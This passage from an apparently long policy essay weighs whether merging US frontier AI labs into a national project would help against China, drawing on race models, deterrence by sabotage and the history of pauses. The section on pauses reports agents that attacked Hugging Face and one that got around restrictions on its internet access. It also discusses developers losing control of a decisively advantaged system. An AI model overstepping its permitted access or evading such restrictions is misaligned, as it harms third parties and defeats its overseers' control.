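Secrecy depends on staff, and American AI relies heavily on researchers from abroad. A senior researcher at a leading laboratory told the Harrises that "well over 50%" of researchers there were foreign-born and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. That is one person's estimate, but broader figures are similar. The think tank MacroPolo found that, among researchers at American institutions who had papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United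 States. When Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, all 11 of the new researchers it named were immigrants, and seven had been born in China.

The concern about spying is reasonable. Former officials told the Harrises that Chinese intelligence pressures people of Chinese origin, including some American citizens, by threatening their relatives in China. But nationality is only a rough guide to loyalty. Of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs was born in Germany and the other three in the United States.

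If the project were classified, most of its researchers would need a security clearance, which the United States normally grants only to citizens. Foreigners can sometimes get a Limited Access Authorization, but it does not extend to top-secret work. The Harrises propose greatly expanding that programme and creating a faster vetting process. A top-secret clearance took roughly eight months on average in early 2025, about as long as the American lead. Foreign-born researchers who have become citizens could apply, so the share of researchers excluded would be well below the share born abroad. There is no public figure for the share excluded.

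If the rules excluded 30 per cent of the researchers and progress were proportional to their number, the project would lose about seven months of progress over two years. It would lose about four months if progress rose only with the square root of their number, because the last people hired add less than the first. Either loss would cancel a good part of the benefit of pooling chips. The project could reduce the loss by letting uncleared staff do less sensitive work, but it would then have to divide its research into compartments.

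So far the United States has kept most of these people. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019, and found in 2025 that 87 still were. But some prominent researchers have moved to Chinese companies, including Wu Yonghui, who left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. China also depends less than it once did on researchers returning from abroad. A Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek's researchers found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

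Another researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic in 2025, partly because he objected to its statements about China, and joined Google DeepMind, so his skills stayed in the United States. A single project would remove that option for people who fell out with it or failed its vetting.

The United States has made this mistake before. In 1950 it withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected he was a communist. It kept him under partial house arrest until 1955, then let him leave for China, where he became a leader of the country's missile programme.

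## How each government responds to the other

Whether a merger lengthens the American lead depends partly on whether it frightens Beijing into trying harder. Nobody has tested this, and there is little evidence on how China would react. The evidence that exists suggests China could do somewhat more than it does now, but probably not enough to gain more than the United States would from the merger.

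### What China's answer would do to the lead

Suppose the United States leads China by eight months and gains another 12 through a merger. Pooling the five laboratories' chips might add about that many months' growth in compute. Suppose China then pools its own laboratories. The last column of the table shows how much of the US lead remains if the United States later stops for six months to work on safety while China continues.

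| China's gain | American lead | Lead after a six-month American pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 14 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 18 months | 2 months | China leads by 4 months |

If compute at the largest American laboratory grows fourfold a year, it grows eightfold (4^1.5) in 18 months. For China to gain 18 months from pooling alone, the pooled project would therefore need eight times the compute of China's largest developer. China had chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so this would be possible only if its largest developer had the equivalent of no more than about 250,000. The project would also have to take every chip in the country and get different brands to work together.

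An eightfold jump is conceivable because so many developers share China's chips. On these figures, OpenAI would have had seven times as much compute as China's largest developer, but a merged American project would have only about three times as much as a merged Chinese one.

Timing also matters. If the American gain came within a year and China took two years to gain its 18 months at a steady rate, the American lead would grow to 11 months by the end of the first year, then shrink to two months by the end of the second. Someone who expects the race to end within a year could therefore give China's response little weight, but someone who expects a longer race should worry about it.

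### Would a merger wake Beijing up?

The most direct evidence comes from *Why a US AI 'Manhattan Project' could backfire*, in which Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reported on a two-week trip to China. He found considerable competence there but a lack of funding and political will for an attempt at AGI. When he asked what might prompt the leadership to pursue it, most people said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile project led by the US government would do so fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that such a project could easily defeat its own purpose. He thought anyone who wanted to preserve the US lead should either hope the status quo lasts or combine the project with much stricter export controls.

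This is a guess that Todd heard from people who mostly had no answer, so it is weak evidence. Chinese laboratories also raised a lot of money in 2026, so political will is now the main thing a merger might supply.

Official statements fit Todd's account. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Central Science and Technology Commission, has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* includes the remark in an imagined debate about whether China is racing to AGI. The sceptic takes Ding at his word and jokes that the AI Plus programme means AI plus anything except AGI. The believer dismisses the remark as diplomacy to avoid alarming Washington, and points out that Huawei had a prominent place at a meeting between Xi Jinping and business leaders. A government would make this statement whether or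 not it was secretly racing, so the statement is weak evidence for either side.

The two governments may also mean different things by AGI. Chinese laboratories define it as a system "smart enough to do human work", according to Asia Society. A government that wants AI to do useful work throughout the economy could be pursuing much the same goal without calling it a race.

The opposing view is that China is already moving as fast as it can, so a merger could provoke little extra effort. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China has already absorbed the Manhattan Project's main lessons, which it identifies as talent and steady research funding. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Chinese route to AGI that relies less on ever larger language models. In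 2021, scientists in Beijing proposed supplementing such models with agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings. A version is on trial in Wuhan, with plans to extend it nationwide. Neither source shows how much effort, if any, China's leadership is holding back.

China's chip purchases are more informative. If Beijing wanted as much compute as possible, it would buy the best American chips it could get. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said this was because China was trying to build its own industry. Bessent has reasons to play down the sales, and some buyers may have disliked the terms. But if he is broadly right, China has chosen to go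 without compute it could have had, though its government could reverse that choice within months if it became frightened.

Washington controls much of this reserve because it can refuse the licences. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Rented chips made up more than a third of Chinese compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. This lends some support to Todd's advice to combine any state project with stricter controls, though stricter controls might also help convince Beijing that it was in a race.

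Trump's order compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, so Chinese reactions to the mission are a weak test of how China responds to an American state programme. A commentary on China-US Focus treated AI as a protracted contest and argued that the atomic analogy was wrong, since AI has no single breakthrough to aim for. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post presented the mission as a sign of weakness, because a state that had once owned its laboratories was now "a mere tenant". These are only two writers' opinions about a programme much milder than a merger, but they suggest that the name "Manhattan Project" alone is not enough to cause panic.

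### The dialogue that began in 2026

The two governments now have a forum where they could explain their intentions. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, though the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

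In a speech before his next trip to China, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human was involved. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

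In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be likely to prompt a report.

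Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It does not limit how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent said the Shenzhen agreement would not affect the competition. Chris McGuire thinks the relationship may not allow much more than these modest results, because China is near enough to the front to believe it can catch up. Washington could use the talks to tell Beijing that a merger was defensive, but Beijing would have no way to check whether that was true.

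### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal model of an AI race. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

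A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That victory is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore holds back only if

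(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

So a leader can afford more safety when its lead is longer and when the runner-up minds losing less.

Teams can take less care when they know each other's capabilities. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of n teams then chooses a safety level s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where e measures how much a team minds another team winning. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five choose 0.2. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's average safety falls from 0.5 to 0.33, the average gap between them, because a team that knows it is just ahead or just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer when teams know only their own capabilities and hardly care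 who wins, because the winner is more likely to be capable enough to take precautions and still win.

A merger removes the domestic rivals but not the foreign one. We can show the effect by applying the condition above to each rival separately, with the leader limited by whichever rival is most tempted to undercut it. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Domestic rival | China | Safety the leader can afford |
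|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | Gap 0.1, enmity 0.25 | Gap 0.4, enmity 0.8 | 0.40, limited by the domestic rival |
| Merger, China does nothing new | None | Gap 0.5, enmity 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Merger, China keeps pace | None | Gap 0.4, enmity 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Merger, China gains more and feels threatened | None | Gap 0.3, enmity 1 | 0.30 |

Merging makes the race safer in the second and third cases, even though China keeps pace in the third. In the last case, merging makes the race more dangerous than it was between separate companies. If China had already been the more pressing rival, removing the domestic rivals would have made no difference.

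The model leaves out government. Even without a merger, a law setting a minimum level of safety for every American laboratory would stop them from undercutting each other on safety. Rivals also sometimes push each other towards safety, according to Forethought, by scrutinising each other's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible. Teams inside a merged project might also keep racing each other. These points reduce the benefit of removing domestic rivals, but an American law would not restrain China.

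### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing defeats itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. But if China understands it, an American project threatens China's survival and gives China a reason to steal from the project or attack it. China keeps pace if its spies can get in, and may turn to force if they can't.

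They see three ways for the United States to avoid that risk of war. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which they doubt because it would need so much power and so many chips and people. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety. This third point counts against merging in particular, because the long lead that advocates of merging want would also make an attack more tempting.

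If an AI system could give a country a decisive advantage, its developers would also be more likely to lose control of it. A system that suddenly outclassed every army and every other AI would have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to adapt the methods for controlling it. If the developers did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China.

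Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In the table, the first number in each cell is the value to the state choosing the row.

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The printed table swaps the payoffs for the two mixed outcomes, in which one state races and the other holds back. This must be a mistake, because holding back would then be the better choice whatever the other state did, and there would be no dilemma. With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 8 and being left behind were worth −10, a state would need to be about 85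 per cent sure that the other would hold back.

One of their own examples shows how hard restraint could be. In it, the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China builds one, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. Restraint would make sense only if an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

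They think inspectors could achieve this, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would have few links to the rest of the economy. That description probably doesn't fit today's industry, in which companies use the same chips and often the same models for research and for customers. A secret national project would be more separate from civilian AI than five companies with products to sell, so merging the companies might make an agreement easier to verify if both governments wanted one.

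Another reply is that the argument applies only if superintelligence brings a sudden and decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that rivals could keep up if the technology developed gradually. An American who wants a merger mainly for economic strength or better cyber defence can reject that premise. A further reply is that the argument is about racing, and five companies can race to superintelligence without a merger. But a state project adds a declared national purpose, which makes it much harder for Beijing to treat the work as ordinary commerce.

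### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI. They warn that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, possibly a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's summary, *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate can expect its rivals to hack and corrupt its training runs or, if that fails, bomb its data centres, so no state can expect to win by rushing ahead. If the Harrises' security experts were right, such an attack could also be cheap.

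The nuclear comparison has weaknesses. A missile launch is unmistakable, while a bid for superintelligence would consist of ordinary steps such as building data centres and hiring researchers. Beijing would have to decide which step was intolerable, and might act too early or too late. Sabotage also destroys machines more easily than knowledge, so it might delay a project by months without ending it. An attack on American soil could also start a war, which China would probably rather avoid. Since 2022 the United States has openly restricted China's supply of advanced chips, and American companies have openly pursued AGI, yet no Chinese attack is known to have disabled an American AI data centre. That suggests Beijing's threshold for sabotage is high, but it doesn't show whether a national project would cross it.

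### Misjudging the rival

Governments respond to what they believe about a rival, and those beliefs have often been wrong. The Manhattan Project began largely because physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The fear was reasonable in 1939, since German chemists had just discovered fission and Germany soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb could not affect the war, and German physicists continued a small effort to build a reactor. By early 1944 British intelligence thought that Germany had no large programme. General Groves wanted firmer proof, and an American mission found it in captured papers in Strasbourg that November.

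An error about a rival, Germany, helped to start the Manhattan Project. By the time the error was corrected, the project had more than 100,000 workers, and it did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience once the German threat had gone.

The CIA later made the opposite error and underestimated the Soviet Union. In July 1949 it thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested their first one the next month. Always assuming the worst about a rival would have been wrong about Germany and right about the Soviet Union.

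American opinion about Chinese AI has swung in a similar way. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Commission called for a race to AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* says the Commission had only "threadbare evidence" that China was racing. The belief that it was racing was already strong in the White House. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites Axios reporters who found in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials returned to the subject of China.

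That month DeepSeek released R1. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, partly because many people thought DeepSeek's model had cost $5.6 million in total, when the company had reported that figure for one training run. Commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment". In February Ferguson (2025) said DeepSeek had reached parity with American products, and called for a public and private mobilisation on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Yet R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Chinese models have since remained months behind. R1 showed that a Chinese laboratory was very good, but it was weak evidence of parity and no evidence that the Chinese state was organising a race.

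In May 2025 Michael Kuiken, a member of the Commission, said he assumed that China's best work was "behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume so, according to The Washington Times (2025). This assumption may be prudent for someone who defends computer networks, but it is a flawed basis for deciding whether to race because no evidence could ever count against it.

If both governments reason this way, each can provoke the other to speed up. Suppose each overestimates the other's gains by 50% and matches the gain it perceives. If the United States gains 12 months, China believes it has gained 18 and makes an 18-month gain of its own. Washington takes that for 27 months and tries to match it in turn.

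A secret merged project would make such errors more likely. Beijing can now learn a lot about American progress by using the AI models that companies sell. If releases stopped, Chinese analysts would have to guess, and they would probably overestimate that progress. This seems to conflict with the race model's finding that ignorance makes teams safer, but the teams in that model make unbiased guesses, which frightened officials may not do.

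A project could try to correct for this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a centralised project have its own division to track rivals' progress and prepare responses to a theft, a military threat or a foreign breakthrough. The division would need to be independent, because a project that exists to beat China has an interest in believing that China is close.

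### What a lead is for

The strongest safety argument for merging is that a longer lead would let the United States slow down at a dangerous moment. This works only if the United States still has that lead after China responds and is willing to give up some of it by slowing down.

Competing companies can pause some of their training for a while, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported that the company then shelved the planned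 release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

None of these pauses stopped the industry. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the second OpenAI incident. When one company pauses, the others carry on, so the country loses little of its lead, but the arrival of more dangerous models is barely delayed. If a merged project paused, all American frontier development would stop, and the lead would shrink every month unless China slowed down as well. China might slow down somewhat, since its laboratories copy American models.

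Competition makes companies reluctant to pause for long. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A merger would solve this coordination problem at home, and a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act might also solve it.

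In a merged project, the same technical staff would raise the alarm, but the government would decide whether to stop, and the American government has shown little wish to. Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Bessent described the technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is a reason to preserve it rather than use it to pause. A later president might think differently, but the bomb project's history supports Forethought's worry that a merger would make pausing politically harder. Its managers did not slow down after November 1944, even though they had a very long lead by then.

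Hastings-Woodhouse suggests ways to keep open the option of stopping. Congress could give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block new training runs. The project could set thresholds in advance at which work must halt, and let technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency stop. These rules would help only if the president and Congress respected them when they believed China was close behind.

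Many useful precautions may not require a long lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. That is plausible for testing and reporting, which a law could require of separate companies, but less so for a pause of several months. A pause would not reduce the United States' lead if China paused for as long, but each government would need a way to check that the other had really stopped. The experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the new dialogue to go that far.
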